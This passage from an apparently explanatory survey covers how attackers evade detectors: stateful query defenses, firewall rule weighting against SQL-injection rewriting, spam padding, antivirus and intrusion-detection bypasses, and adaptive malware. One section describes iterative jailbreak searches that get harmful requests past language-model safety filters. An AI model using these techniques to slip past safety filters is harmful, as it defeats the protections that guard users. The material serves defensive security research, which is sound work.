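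Part of this protection came from keeping the picture-comparison method secret. Chen and colleagues calculated that each banned account would reveal only about 5.6 bits of information about the method, so an attacker would probably need thousands of accounts to learn enough to imitate it.

Such a defense would protect a simple hand-weighted detector less. Chen and colleagues' version can't react until an account has sent 50 inputs, but an attacker could try every combination of the invented filter's signals with 16 inputs.

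### How attackers responded

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises Chen and colleagues' defense for clearing its memory after each detection, which helps a persistent attacker with several accounts. The Blacklight defense instead compares each input with those from all users and rejects close matches, so opening more accounts doesn't help.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a way around this as well. Their method uses the first rejections to estimate how similar two inputs can be before the defense rejects one, then keeps later probes just different enough to pass. They tested six attacks on Blacklight and three other defenses, usually with 100 images or malware samples per test. Unmodified attacks on Blacklight never succeeded. With the new method, at least one attack succeeded on 99% or more of the samples for every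 combination of dataset and rejection-based defense. At commercial prices, the defense added from less than $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack.

Feng and colleagues beat Chen and colleagues' defense without the new method, by spreading ordinary attacks over several accounts. These attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. Two or three accounts could be enough if any wrong label would do, while forcing a particular label took 18 to 21.

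Making Blacklight stricter helped little. One change raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack on a text classifier from 100% to zero, but an early adaptation of the new method raised it to 78%.

Similarity also causes false alarms, because harmless inputs can resemble each other. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists this among the main weaknesses of comparing inputs one by one. Lee and colleagues give the example of successive frames from a surveillance camera. To avoid such false alarms, their defense also checks how the classifier's scores change over time. In an attack, each probe depends on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern that camera frames should not produce. The defense also makes random choices when comparing inputs and hides them from the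 attacker. These hidden choices are closer to Kerckhoffs's idea of a key than a set of weights is. The defense held up against Feng and colleagues' method and detected up to 100% of attacks, but it had a false alarm rate of up to 6%, which is high for a service that rarely faces attacks.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) set attackers against language-model filters in a similar test. Their stateful defense groups requests from all users by meaning. When a group reaches five requests, a second language model reads a sample and decides whether to block the whole group. The attackers tried to get 35 harmful requests through, seeing only whether each request passed. Against a filter that judged each request alone, two automated search methods got 77% and 80% of them through. The stateful defense cut these rates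 to 0% and 9%.

Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both searches in two ways. Spreading the probes over many small groups raised the success rates to 97% and 100%, and still worked at least 89% of the time when the attacker and defender used different tools to predict the groups. Misleading the model that reads the groups, with a technique developed offline on a substitute, raised both rates to 100%. These searches could use up to 9,600 or 250,000 probes per harmful request, depending on the method. Success meant only that the filter let a request through. The researchers did not check whether a model would have given a useful answer.

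The defense also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the filter alone did. Attackers could make this worse by mixing harmful requests with ordinary questions on a popular topic, so that the defense blocked everyone who asked about it. 250 such requests, 0.1% of all traffic, raised the false alarm rate by another 5.2 percentage points.

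## One set of firewall rules under hand-set, learned and attack-trained weights

When attacks get past a hand-weighted detector, the weights or the signals may be at fault. Changing the weights can't help if an attack triggers no signal, but it may help if noise from poor signals outweighs a useful one in the score. Researchers can tell the two faults apart by keeping the signals, changing only the weights and measuring what improves. They have done this with the OWASP Core Rule Set, one of the most widely used collections of firewall rules.

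### How the rules score a request

The Core Rule Set (CRS) is an open-source project of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for web security. Its rules run on firewalls that inspect requests to a website, such as the open-source ModSecurity and commercial products from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Each rule is a text pattern, and 62 of the 319 rules in version 4.0.0 target SQL injection. In the textbook case, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into the username box of a login page. If the site copies that text into its database query, the fragment can cancel the password check.

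Each matching rule adds points to a request based on the rule's severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. By default, the firewall blocks a request that reaches 5 points, so one critical rule is enough. A request that matches only two notice rules scores 4 and passes, but any other pair of matching rules blocks it.

The CRS project's *Anomaly Scoring* explains why the threshold is so low. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack may be covered by only one rule, and a threshold above 5 would let it through every time.

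The weights hardly matter at this threshold. A critical rule worth 50 points would block no more requests than one worth 5, and an attacker has to suppress every critical rule that fires. The weights matter more at higher thresholds, where a single critical rule may not be enough to block a request. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 (the default) and 60 for the same rules. If the rules keep their usual points, seven critical rules can fire without a block at 40. The CRS project names Cloudflare in a warning that thresholds like these "will result in bypasses". But Cloudflare also has to consider false alarms, and cautions that even ordinary file uploads may trigger a block at 25.

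Besides setting the threshold for how many points a request may collect, operators choose a paranoia level, which determines which rules run. The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels. Level 1 should hardly ever raise a false alarm, and each higher level keeps the rules below it and adds more aggressive ones. Level 2 adds many more patterns for SQL injection, including some that the CRS project had removed from the default set after complaints about false alarms. Level 4 flags nearly every attack but also a lot of legitimate traffic.

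Level 1 does fairly well against static attacks. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), ModSecurity detected 792 of the 901 SQL injections (87.9%) that a commercial scanner sent to a deliberately vulnerable website. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an older version of the rules, at level 1 and a threshold of 5, caught 113 of 117 web attacks but also blocked 15 of 75 harmless requests, far more than "hardly ever".

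Some attacks were missed because the rules did not check the field that contained them, which changing the weights could not have fixed. The CRS project (2025) describes a tester who found requests that got past the rules. He extended four SQL injection rules to the user-agent header, the field in which a browser identifies itself. At level 2, the rules then stopped 82% of these attacks but also raised new false alarms.

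### Learned weights and additional rules

In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) kept the SQL injection rules and used a program to set the weights. They took 25,000 harmless samples from a collection of real web traffic. Their 25,000 attacks came from public collections and from sqlmap, a tool that generates SQL injections, which they ran with scripts that disguise its output. They fitted the weights on 40,000 of these samples and tested them on the other 10,000.

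To compare the weights fairly, they chose a separate threshold for each detector, at which it flagged 1% of harmless requests. The table shows the detection rates at that point, with logistic regression as the learning method:

| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules | Hand-set weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% | 99.34% |
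| 4 | 60 | 68.55% | 99.34% |

Learning made no difference at level 1. Even a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can respond to any combination of rules, detected exactly 92.50% of attacks. The remaining attacks probably triggered none of the 20 rules, or only rules that harmless requests also triggered, so the limit was in the rules rather than the weights. Level 2 adds 31 rules, which supplied nearly all of the missing information. The learned weights made use of it, but the hand-set weights did worse with the extra rules than without them.

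The fixed false alarm rate explains this. Suppose one of the new rules is critical and fires on 3% of harmless requests. With a threshold of 5, the firewall would block at least 3% of harmless traffic. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold above 5. Every attack that fires only a single critical rule then gets through. A learning algorithm can give the noisy rule a small weight, or none, and leave the others as they are.

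At a fixed threshold, extra rules can only add detections. In the *WAF-A-MoLE* benchmark (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020), which did not hold the false alarm rate constant, ModSecurity's detection rate rose from 86.10% at the lowest levels to 96.46% at the highest.

The comparison somewhat understates how well hand-set weights can work, because the CRS project does not expect operators to run the higher levels untuned. It tells them to keep the threshold at 5 and write exceptions for rules that fire on their own site's legitimate traffic. Until the exceptions are ready, they can run a higher level without counting its points, which in effect gives the new rules a weight of zero. Writing the exceptions for level 4 could take many weeks. Scano and colleagues tested the rules without such exceptions, so their program partly learned to make corrections that a patient administrator would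 have made by hand.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict Dawes's finding that crude weights often match fitted ones. Dawes assumed that people know whether each variable should raise or lower the score. Every CRS rule raises it, but the learning algorithm gave some rules negative weights because they were more common in harmless requests. Scano and colleagues also had 40,000 samples for 60 rules, while Dawes's rough figure of 15 to 20 cases per variable would call for at most 1,200.

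### An attacker that follows the score

None of those attacks had adapted to the weights they faced. To produce attacks that did, Floris and colleagues turned to WAF-A-MoLE, a program that Demetrio and colleagues had built to test firewalls based on machine learning. It starts from an SQL injection that the firewall detects and rewrites it in ways that should not change its effect on the database. The program has seven kinds of edit:

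- changing capital and small letters
- replacing spaces with other blank characters
- inserting comments
- rewriting comments
- writing numbers in another form
- replacing an operator with an equivalent one
- adding conditions that do not affect the result

After each round of random edits, the program uses black-box access to check the firewall's score, keeps the versions that lowered it and edits the most promising one again. It stops when a version scores below the threshold.

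Using the scores to guide the edits made a large difference in Demetrio and colleagues' experiments. For each classifier, they compared one run of the program with the best of 100 runs that made the same edits at random. Random editing did not defeat SQLiGoT, a detector that represents a query as a graph of its parts, but the guided search defeated all four versions of it. Some weaker detectors used the same learning method as SQLiGoT on simple counts of the symbols in a query. Demetrio and colleagues attribute SQLiGoT's greater resistance to the structure in its features, so in this case the choice of signals separated detectors that set their weights in similar ways.

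A visitor to a real website usually learns only whether a request got through. This does little to protect the hand-set weights, because anyone can install the rules and read the score, as with SpamAssassin. Weights fitted to one company's traffic would be harder to obtain. Floris and colleagues gave the program the score in every case, so they may have overstated the danger to learned weights.

### Putting a price on the largest weight

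One of the detectors in their study, SecSVM, comes from the work of Demontis and colleagues on Android malware. It is a variant of the support vector machine (SVM), a method that learns a weighted sum. The score is

f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b

where b is a constant, and the detector flags an input when f(x) ≥ 0. The threshold on the weighted sum is therefore −b. Let yᵢ be +1 for an attack in the training data and −1 for a harmless request. An ordinary SVM penalises each example by

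L = max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

This loss is zero only if an attack scores at least 1 or a harmless request scores at most −1, so it penalizes even correctly classified requests that score too close to the threshold on either side.

Now suppose an attacker can switch up to λ rules on or off in each example, and the designer wants the weights that work best after the attacker has done the worst possible damage. By the largest-weight bound from earlier, λ switches can change the score by at most λ times the largest weight. The designer can add this worst case to the loss instead of simulating every attack:

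minimise Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ maxⱼ |wⱼ|

The new term penalizes the largest rule weight. It is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget on that one rule, although a rule that is either on or off can change only once.

In practice, Floris and colleagues replaced the penalty with a cap t, which kept every weight between −t and t. They chose t by testing several values on the training data, and it was usually 0.5. Suppose b = −1. A request that fires no rules then scores −1 and incurs no loss, while an attack needs rules worth 2 points to reach a score of 1. With a cap of 0.5, at least four rules have to fire, and if four do, the attacker must suppress three of them to get below zero. Without a cap, one rule could be worth all 2 points, and the attacker would only need to suppress that rule.

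Floris and colleagues used the same cap for every rule. In the original version, Demontis and colleagues allowed a separate cap for each feature, because some features are harder for an attacker to change. A designer could then put more weight on those harder-to-change features, as in the reweighted chatbot filter. Demontis and colleagues also pointed out that even weights have a drawback, because the detector has to rely on many signals, some of them redundant, and can't discard as many to keep the model small.

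### The same rules under attack

Floris and colleagues published the full comparison in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in June 2025. They used all 62 SQL injection rules at level 4 and repeated the tests with the smaller sets at lower levels. The test attacks were adaptive because WAF-A-MoLE optimised them separately against each detector, using up to 2,000 queries.

They ran everything on both the ModSec-Learn collection described above and a dataset from Demetrio and colleagues. The second dataset contains attacks from sqlmap and a similar tool, and harmless database queries that a program generated from a small grammar. The table gives detection rates at level 4 with a 1% false alarm rate. The ordinary SVM and logistic regression used a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (ℓ2), a standard way to keep weights moderate.

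| Weights | ModSec-Learn data, no attack | Under attack | WAF-A-MoLE data, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 75.71% | 30.85% | 61.00% | 39.12% |
| Learned, SVM | 99.41% | 70.66% | 86.80% | 62.95% |
| Learned, logistic | 99.46% | 87.61% | 85.95% | 58.37% |
| Capped (SecSVM) | 99.50% | 98.26% | 82.58% | 58.68% |

On the ModSec-Learn data, the weights were the main problem. With the same rules and attack program, more than two thirds of the attacks got past the hand-set weights, and fewer than 2% got past the capped weights. The ordinary SVM and logistic regression were almost equally accurate before the attack, but 17 percentage points apart under it.

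Static tests can miss such differences completely. At level 1, the hand-set and the capped weights both detected 92.80% of the unaltered attacks. When the attacks were altered to evade detection, the hand-set weights detected 59.50% and the capped weights 86.50%.

The cap alone can't explain the advantage over the hand-set weights, since those are also fairly even, with the heaviest rule counting only 2.5 times as much as the lightest. But the hand-set weights don't reflect which rules fire on a site's harmless traffic. At level 4 this forces the threshold up, as the earlier example showed, so an attacker can trigger several rules and still pass. SecSVM both capped its weights and fitted them to the traffic.

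The cap did worse on the WAF-A-MoLE data. Under attack, SecSVM detected slightly less than the ordinary SVM, and both missed more than a third of the attacks. SecSVM did much better with fewer rules, detecting 80.78% at level 2 before the attack and 76.71% under it. Floris and colleagues suggest that the program exploited the rules added at levels 3 and 4, by removing patterns that the detectors relied on. A cap limits how much each rule can contribute, but it doesn't stop an easy edit from suppressing several rules together.

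Even when attacks were not adapted to evade detection, no detector in the study caught more than about 87% of those in this dataset at 1% false alarms. The random forest did best, but the best weighted sum came within half a percentage point of it, so the signals limited detection here. One reason is probably that the harmless examples are database queries, and rules that look for database commands in web requests will tend to fire on harmless commands too. The ModSec-Learn data uses real web traffic for its harmless examples, which is closer to what a firewall normally handles.

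### Training on the attacks

Floris and colleagues then fitted a detector, ran the attack program WAF-A-MoLE against it, added the rewritten attacks to the training data with the label "attack", and refitted the weights. On each dataset, 5,000 of the training attacks were rewritten. They tested the retrained detector by running WAF-A-MoLE again to optimise new attacks against it.

| Weights after training on attacks | ModSec-Learn data, no attack | Under attack | WAF-A-MoLE data, no attack | Under attack |
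|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 99.26% | 92.86% | 85.25% | 81.40% |
| Logistic | 99.61% | 94.29% | 84.05% | 80.15% |
| Capped (SecSVM) | 99.65% | 98.41% | 84.15% | 81.84% |

On the WAF-A-MoLE data, attack training raised SecSVM's detection rate under attack from 58.68% to 81.84%, close to its rate on unaltered attacks. The ordinary SVM and logistic regression gained about as much and lost less than two percentage points on unaltered attacks. SecSVM had already reached 76.71% at level 2 without attack training, so leaving out some rules provided most of the same gain.

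This kind of training avoids the formula's pessimistic assumption that the attacker can switch any rule at will, because WAF-A-MoLE can make only the changes that its edits produce. Some of those edits set off other rules by accident, and the retrained SVM gave more weight to those rules. That is sensible against WAF-A-MoLE, but it is also the main reason to doubt the results, because Floris and colleagues used the same program to train the detectors and to test them. The test attacks were new, but they came from the same seven kinds of edit and left the same kinds of accidental traces. An attacker with other edits might leave none of these traces. The study tested neither such an attacker nor one who exploits differences in how the firewall and the website parse a request, which can hide an attack from every rule.

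This objection does not apply to the capped weights in the first table, because the SecSVM that detected 98.26% on the ModSec-Learn data was trained without rewritten attacks. However, WAF-A-MoLE keeps only edits that immediately lower the score, so it can get stuck, as Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the attacks that SecSVM caught might have passed after a more thorough search. The study also covers only SQL injection, where dozens of rules overlap and weight can be spread across them. That is not possible for an attack that only one rule detects.

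Floris and colleagues say that the weights from a linear model can go straight into the Core Rule Set, so an operator could keep the list of fired rules that makes such detectors easy to read. Operators would still need to label traffic from their own site, retrain the model as the site and the attacks changed, and watch for negative weights.

### Attacks written by language models

In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) tested the rules against a different attacker by measuring how many SQL injections written by language models would get past ten firewalls. Six of these were ModSecurity and Coraza, two open-source firewalls that run the Core Rule Set (CRS), each at levels 1 to 3. Two others were research firewalls that learn directly from the text of a request instead of using the CRS rules as signals.

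RADAGAS, the study's main method, gives a language model examples from a library of known attack techniques. Between 0% and 5.70% of the injections it produced got past the rule-based firewalls. Its best versions got 92.49% and 80.48% of their injections past the two learned firewalls. GenSQLi, an earlier method that builds attacks from templates, did best against the rule-based firewalls, getting 16.26% of its injections past ModSecurity at level 1.

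These percentages are shares of generated injections and aren't tied to a 1% false alarm rate, so they aren't directly comparable with the detection rates above. Still, they suggest that learning alone is not enough to protect a firewall. The detectors that held up best in Floris and colleagues' study had learned their weights, but their signals were patterns that experts had written over many years.

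An injection that gets past the firewall must also work on the database behind it. When Karakoc and Yilmaz ran the injections on a real database behind a vulnerable website, 60% to 64% of those from RADAGAS worked, compared with 21% to 37% of those from the older methods. Some of the injections that passed at level 1 may therefore have been harmless. On the other hand, the language models in the test were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all at least a year old when the study appeared, and an attacker can now use much stronger ones.

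## Spam filters, intrusion detection and malware scanners

WAF-A-MoLE gets past detectors by rewriting the attack. Attackers can also leave the attack unchanged and add harmless content until the score drops, or make the attack resemble normal activity. Or they can exploit a difference between how the detector and its target read the same input, so that the signal for the attack never fires.

### Padding spam with good words

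Adding innocent words to a spam message can lower only part of its SpamAssassin score. Most of the filter's rules add points that these words can't cancel, but the words can lower the contribution of its naive Bayes component. Suppose this component can subtract at most 2 points. A message with 9 points from the other rules would still score at least 7 after any amount of padding, which is above the default spam threshold of 5. A message with 6 points could drop to 4 and get through.

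In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words spammers have to add when a filter with learned weights is used alone. They attacked naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, the same two types as in their work on reverse engineering. The thresholds were loose enough that the filters flagged 10% of legitimate test mail, although some of these errors came from users mislabelling messages.

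The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. For the attacks without probes, it gives the result for the best of four collections of ordinary English.

| How the spammer chose words | Words, naive Bayes | Probes | Words, maximum entropy | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 0 | 845 | 0 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
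| First good words found by testing the filter | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best words found by testing the filter | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already padded their mail with them.

To test words on the filter, the attacker starts with a message that is only just blocked and adds one word at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. To find the best ones, the attacker also adds a word typical of spam and keeps the good words that outweigh it.

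The attacker can then reuse the same list for many different messages, which reduces the average number of probes per message. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 probes reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 probes might be too many.

Lowd and Meek also tested whether retraining would help. Before retraining, adding up to 100 good words to each message made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the word list. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either list. They then retrained the filters with 5,000 recent messages, including padded spam, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

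However, the spam in the final test was padded with words from the same lists as the spam used for retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the spammer switched words whenever the filter adapted. With hand-set weights, a person would have to make each correction.

### A malware scanner misled by a game

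A similar attack worked on Cylance's commercial antivirus product, which had a very different design. It used a neural network to judge program files. The network passed 7,000 features of a file through three layers of learned weights to produce a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). Each layer also transformed its results nonlinearly, so the score was not a simple weighted sum.

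Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's malware scanner and gained white-box access to its scoring. Many of the features it scored depended on which strings of text a file contained. Most features of a program are hard to change, but anyone can append text to a file without affecting how it runs.

The researchers also found a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. They guessed that the network might have learned to give higher scores to files containing the game's strings, so they added those strings to malicious files. The score of a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common kinds of malware in May 2019 and on 88.54% of a sample of 384 malicious files. The selected strings took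 up only 60 kilobytes, and the same ones worked on nearly every file, so disguising another file took almost no effort once the researchers had analysed the product.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85%, but Cylance's own tests found 50%. Three days after learning of the problem, Cylance released a patch that changed weights and signals. The patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, checked files for tampering and strengthened the model to detect when a few features had too much influence.

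Cylance considered the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features in similar ways. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the original method still worked on the home edition.

### Imitating a normal program

Some intrusion detectors learn a pattern of normal activity and raise an alarm when something departs from it. One such detector, pH, watches system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. During training, pH records every sequence of six consecutive calls. Afterwards it counts how many of a program's recent sequences are missing from its records, and slows the program down more as the count rises. The count is a weighted sum in which each unfamiliar sequence adds one point.

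Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, looked for attacks that would leave this score at zero. They assumed that the attacker knows how pH works, can predict most of its records by training a copy on a similar computer, and has already taken control of a program without being noticed. The last assumption is often realistic, because many break-ins of this kind make no system calls until the attacker starts to do damage.

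The attacker can put harmless calls between the harmful ones, such as a request to open a file that doesn't exist. Nearly every system call can serve as padding, because a call with invalid arguments does nothing but still appears in the sequence that pH sees. Let A be the set of sequences that pH accepts without an alarm, and M the set of sequences that do what the attacker wants. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

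A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Wagner and Soto represented both sets as finite-state machines, which are diagrams of the possible next steps. A program could then search for an overlap in less than a second.

Wagner and Soto started with a published exploit for a file server, which pH detected in its original form. Their first search found no way to hide it, because three of its calls never appeared in the server's normal activity. So they changed the attack to add an account with full privileges to the password file, instead of giving the intruder an interactive command line. The new version needed only eight calls, and the search found a way to hide them in a sequence of more than 100. Once the software was ready, this took a few hours.

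The attacker had to give up the command line, but the sequence produced no mismatches, so no choice of threshold or mismatch weights would have caught it. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the recorded normal activity but did not build a working exploit, so this was an attack on paper in Pierazzi and colleagues' sense.

Later detectors also recorded where in the program each call came from and which functions were active at the time. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (2005), Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues presented a way to evade these detectors too.

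### Blending into network traffic

Detectors that watch network traffic have less time to examine each input, so they often rely on simple statistics. One of them, PAYL, learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets, with separate profiles for different services and packet lengths. It flags packets whose mix of bytes is too unusual. Attacks that encrypt themselves with a new key each time have no fixed pattern for a rule to match, but PAYL catches many of them because encrypted data doesn't look like normal traffic.

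*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) describes how to make polymorphic attacks look like normal traffic. The paper assumes that the attacker knows which detector protects the target and already controls a computer that communicates with the target. The attacker doesn't know the detector's exact threshold, but can estimate it from the false alarm rate that operators usually accept.

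The attacker first observes normal traffic to the target and builds a copy of the detector's profile. They then replace each byte value in the attack with one common in normal traffic, pairing the attack's most frequent values with the traffic's most frequent values, and add padding to correct the remaining differences. When the packet arrives, a short decoding program reverses the substitution. This decoder can't be encrypted, so the attacker varies its instructions from one copy to the next.

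In principle, an attacker needs to imitate only one normal packet, because PAYL will accept an attack that has exactly the same byte statistics as a packet it accepts. Fogla and colleagues implemented the method with a real exploit and evaded PAYL. They acknowledge that other detectors, such as those that search packets for executable code, might still catch the attack. Too much padding could also reveal the attack by making the packets unusually large.

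Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best blend is NP-complete, but showed that standard solvers can find one that is nearly as good. As with the knapsack problem earlier, computational difficulty gives the defender little protection in practice.

### When the detector and the target read an input differently

In 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described a more basic weakness of network monitoring. A monitor reads packets on their way to a computer and has to predict how that computer will put them together. If the monitor accepts a packet that the computer discards, the extra bytes can break up a pattern that the monitor would otherwise detect. The monitor also misses part of the attack when it discards a packet that the computer accepts.

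Web firewalls have the same problem when they parse a request. A web form, for example, can arrive as several fields separated by a marker that the request defines. If the firewall and the website split the request at different markers, the firewall may inspect a harmless field and skip the one that contains the attack.

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for such disagreements automatically. They tested five firewalls (Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure, AWS and ModSecurity) in front of sample websites built with popular web software. They started with a simple attack that all five firewalls' standard rules block in an ordinary request. Their program then generated 373,670 requests by altering the structure around the attack but not the attack itself.

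The researchers found 1,207 distinct bypasses, each specific to one pair of firewall and web software. A request counted only if it passed the firewall and the website's software then recovered the attack intact. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted, although many were too damaged for any website to read. The study's abstract lists all five firewalls as bypassed, but its detailed results show no bypasses of AWS.

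ModSecurity and several commercial firewalls ran versions of the Core Rule Set, which contained the right pattern for detecting the attack. But the firewalls never compared that pattern with the part of the request that held the attack, so the rule's weight made no difference.

As a remedy, Akhavani and colleagues propose a program that reads each request strictly by the official standard before it reaches the firewall. The program rejects requests that break the standard and rewrites the others in a uniform format. They tried it on 63 of the successful requests. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked.

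The prototype handles only one of the three request formats in the study. It accepted a set of valid requests from other projects' test suites, but the researchers did not measure how many real visitors it would block. They note that firewall vendors may have to tolerate irregular requests because some customers depend on such requests.

### Rewriting commands around enterprise rules

Wagner and Soto excluded fixed-pattern detectors from their experiments because they considered evading them "child's play". *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) measured how easy it is to evade the rules in Sigma, a large public collection for systems that gather security logs from a company's computers. A single match with one of these rules triggers an alert, with no points to add up.

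Researchers examined 292 rules that look for suspicious commands on Windows. For each rule, they tried to find another command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any new ones. They succeeded completely for 110 rules and partly for 19, together 44% of the total. Another 51 rules were probably open to evasion, but the researchers could not confirm it. Twelve more were faulty and did not detect what their writers had intended.

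The rewrites were simple. They inserted characters that Windows ignores, replaced an option with a synonym, left out unnecessary characters, changed the order of options or wrote a value in another form. These changes didn't make the commands less useful to an attacker, so an attacker gave up almost nothing by evading the rules. Because the rules are public, an attacker can test a command against them before using it. Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to fix the rules by adding every variant.

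AMIDES is a program that runs alongside the detection rules and looks for commands that resemble them. It removes characters that attackers often use to disguise commands, splits each command into words and gives more weight to rare ones. A trained classifier then labels the command as closer to the text of the rules or to the organisation's normal activity. The rules serve as the examples of attacks, so nobody has to collect real ones.

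Uetz and colleagues trained AMIDES on two weeks of activity from an organisation with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two. It detected 358 of their 512 rewritten commands (70%) and raised no false alarms on 74 million harmless events. A more sensitive setting detected 75%, but only about one in ten of its alerts was real. AMIDES also lists the rules an attacker may have evaded, and the correct rule was among the first ten for 95% of the detected commands.

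The false alarm result may not hold on more varied networks. All the events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs, and the events involved only 266 different program names.

The commands were rewritten to evade the Sigma rules, so they were only static attacks on AMIDES. Uetz and colleagues point out that an attacker could adapt to AMIDES by adding words that are common in harmless commands, as in a good word attack. They think this would be difficult because the attacker has only one chance to avoid detection. Each organisation's classifier is also trained on that organisation's activity, so an outsider can't simply download a copy to practise on. But an attacker who had watched the network for a while might know which words to add.

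### Malware and defenses that adapt to each other

Most of these studies change either the attacker or the defense and hold the other fixed. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built both adaptive malware and a defense against it, and let them compete over several rounds on an isolated network. The malware is a small trained agent that changes its timing, file names and appearance when it detects an active defender.

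In July 2026, Luo tested the agent against four existing security tools running on the same computer. It stole files, installed itself permanently and communicated with its operator, and none of the tools detected it. The four included Microsoft Defender for Linux and Suricata, a network monitor with 52,151 rules. But Defender ran without its cloud checks, and another tool, Falco, had only 25 rules, so the test is weak evidence of how often all four would miss an attack in a normal installation.

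Luo's own detector learns which sequences of events are normal on a computer. It also checks for known attack techniques and suspicious timing, and reports the most serious finding instead of adding up points. It detected the agent 93% of the time. After 20 minutes of calibration on a new machine, its false alarm rate was 3.84%.

The timing check relied on the agent acting at regular intervals, while most normal programs alternate between bursts of activity and long pauses. Luo measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, and treated values below 1.5 as suspicious. All 15 of the agent's processes fell below this threshold, but so did one of 15 harmless processes.

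In the competition, Luo created variants of the agent with different settings and let the defense destroy those it found. In the first round, the defense used blacklists and raised no alerts, so the variants did not need to change. In the next round, a program checked for suspicious timing every 90 seconds, a deeper search looked for the malware's files, and all nine variants were destroyed.

Making the timing more irregular backfired at first, because the agent could not pause for more than 15 seconds. Luo then allowed longer pauses and let some variants store their files in ordinary folders instead of hidden ones. One variant with both changes survived all three of its runs and completed its tasks. The defense did not detect it in six patrols.

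Luo had argued that malware needs regular timing to work, and that enough irregularity to pass the check would make it much slower to respond. The successful variant shows that malware can still work despite this delay, at least for the tasks in the experiment. It also casts doubt on the 93% detection rate, which Luo measured against the original agent.

Luo presents the result as blind selection finding an escape that theory had predicted, but the winning round was set up to vary pause lengths and file locations, which had already narrowed the search to the right places. It is still unclear whether malware could find such changes without a researcher's help.

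### Evasion outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from researchers' own tests, even when the target was a commercial product, but there is separate evidence that real attackers use some of these methods. Lowd and Meek describe adding good words as one of spammers' most common techniques, and the filters treated random dictionary words as signs of spam, which confirms that spammers had been adding them. Fogla and colleagues say attackers commonly alter attack packets to avoid detection, and list toolkits that let novices produce attacks that look different each time.

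Wagner and Soto found a more indirect sign in the exploit they had picked almost at random. By default, it tried to escape from a "chroot jail", which confines a program to one part of the file system. Many other exploits contained the same code. Wagner and Soto concluded that once even a weak protection becomes widespread, attackers start to include a countermeasure in all their attacks. Someone who runs such a script may evade a defense without knowing it exists.

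Intruders can also evade enterprise rules by accident, for example by typing a command in a form that the rule's author did not expect. Uetz and colleagues found no reliable data on how often intruders evade rules in practice, whether deliberately or by accident. Luo notes that nobody has seen self-adapting malware succeed on a large scale, and that people still run the most sophisticated intrusions.

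## Detectors of manipulated images, alone and combined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. The altered pictures in Chen and colleagues' experiments were adversarial examples. A person still sees the same dog, but the classifier labels it a truck. By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers label such pictures correctly, and most had failed. Some researchers turned to detecting the altered pictures and refusing to label them, which looked easier.

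Detectors of manipulated images assume that tampering leaves a statistical trace. Changing a picture's pixels to fool a classifier might give the picture an unnatural texture or cause unusual activity inside the classifier's network. The wrong label might also disappear when the picture is slightly blurred. Detectors use these traces much as a mail filter uses its signals, and many compare a score with a fixed threshold.

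### Measuring the change to a picture

The evasion cost is usually measured as distortion, the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x′:

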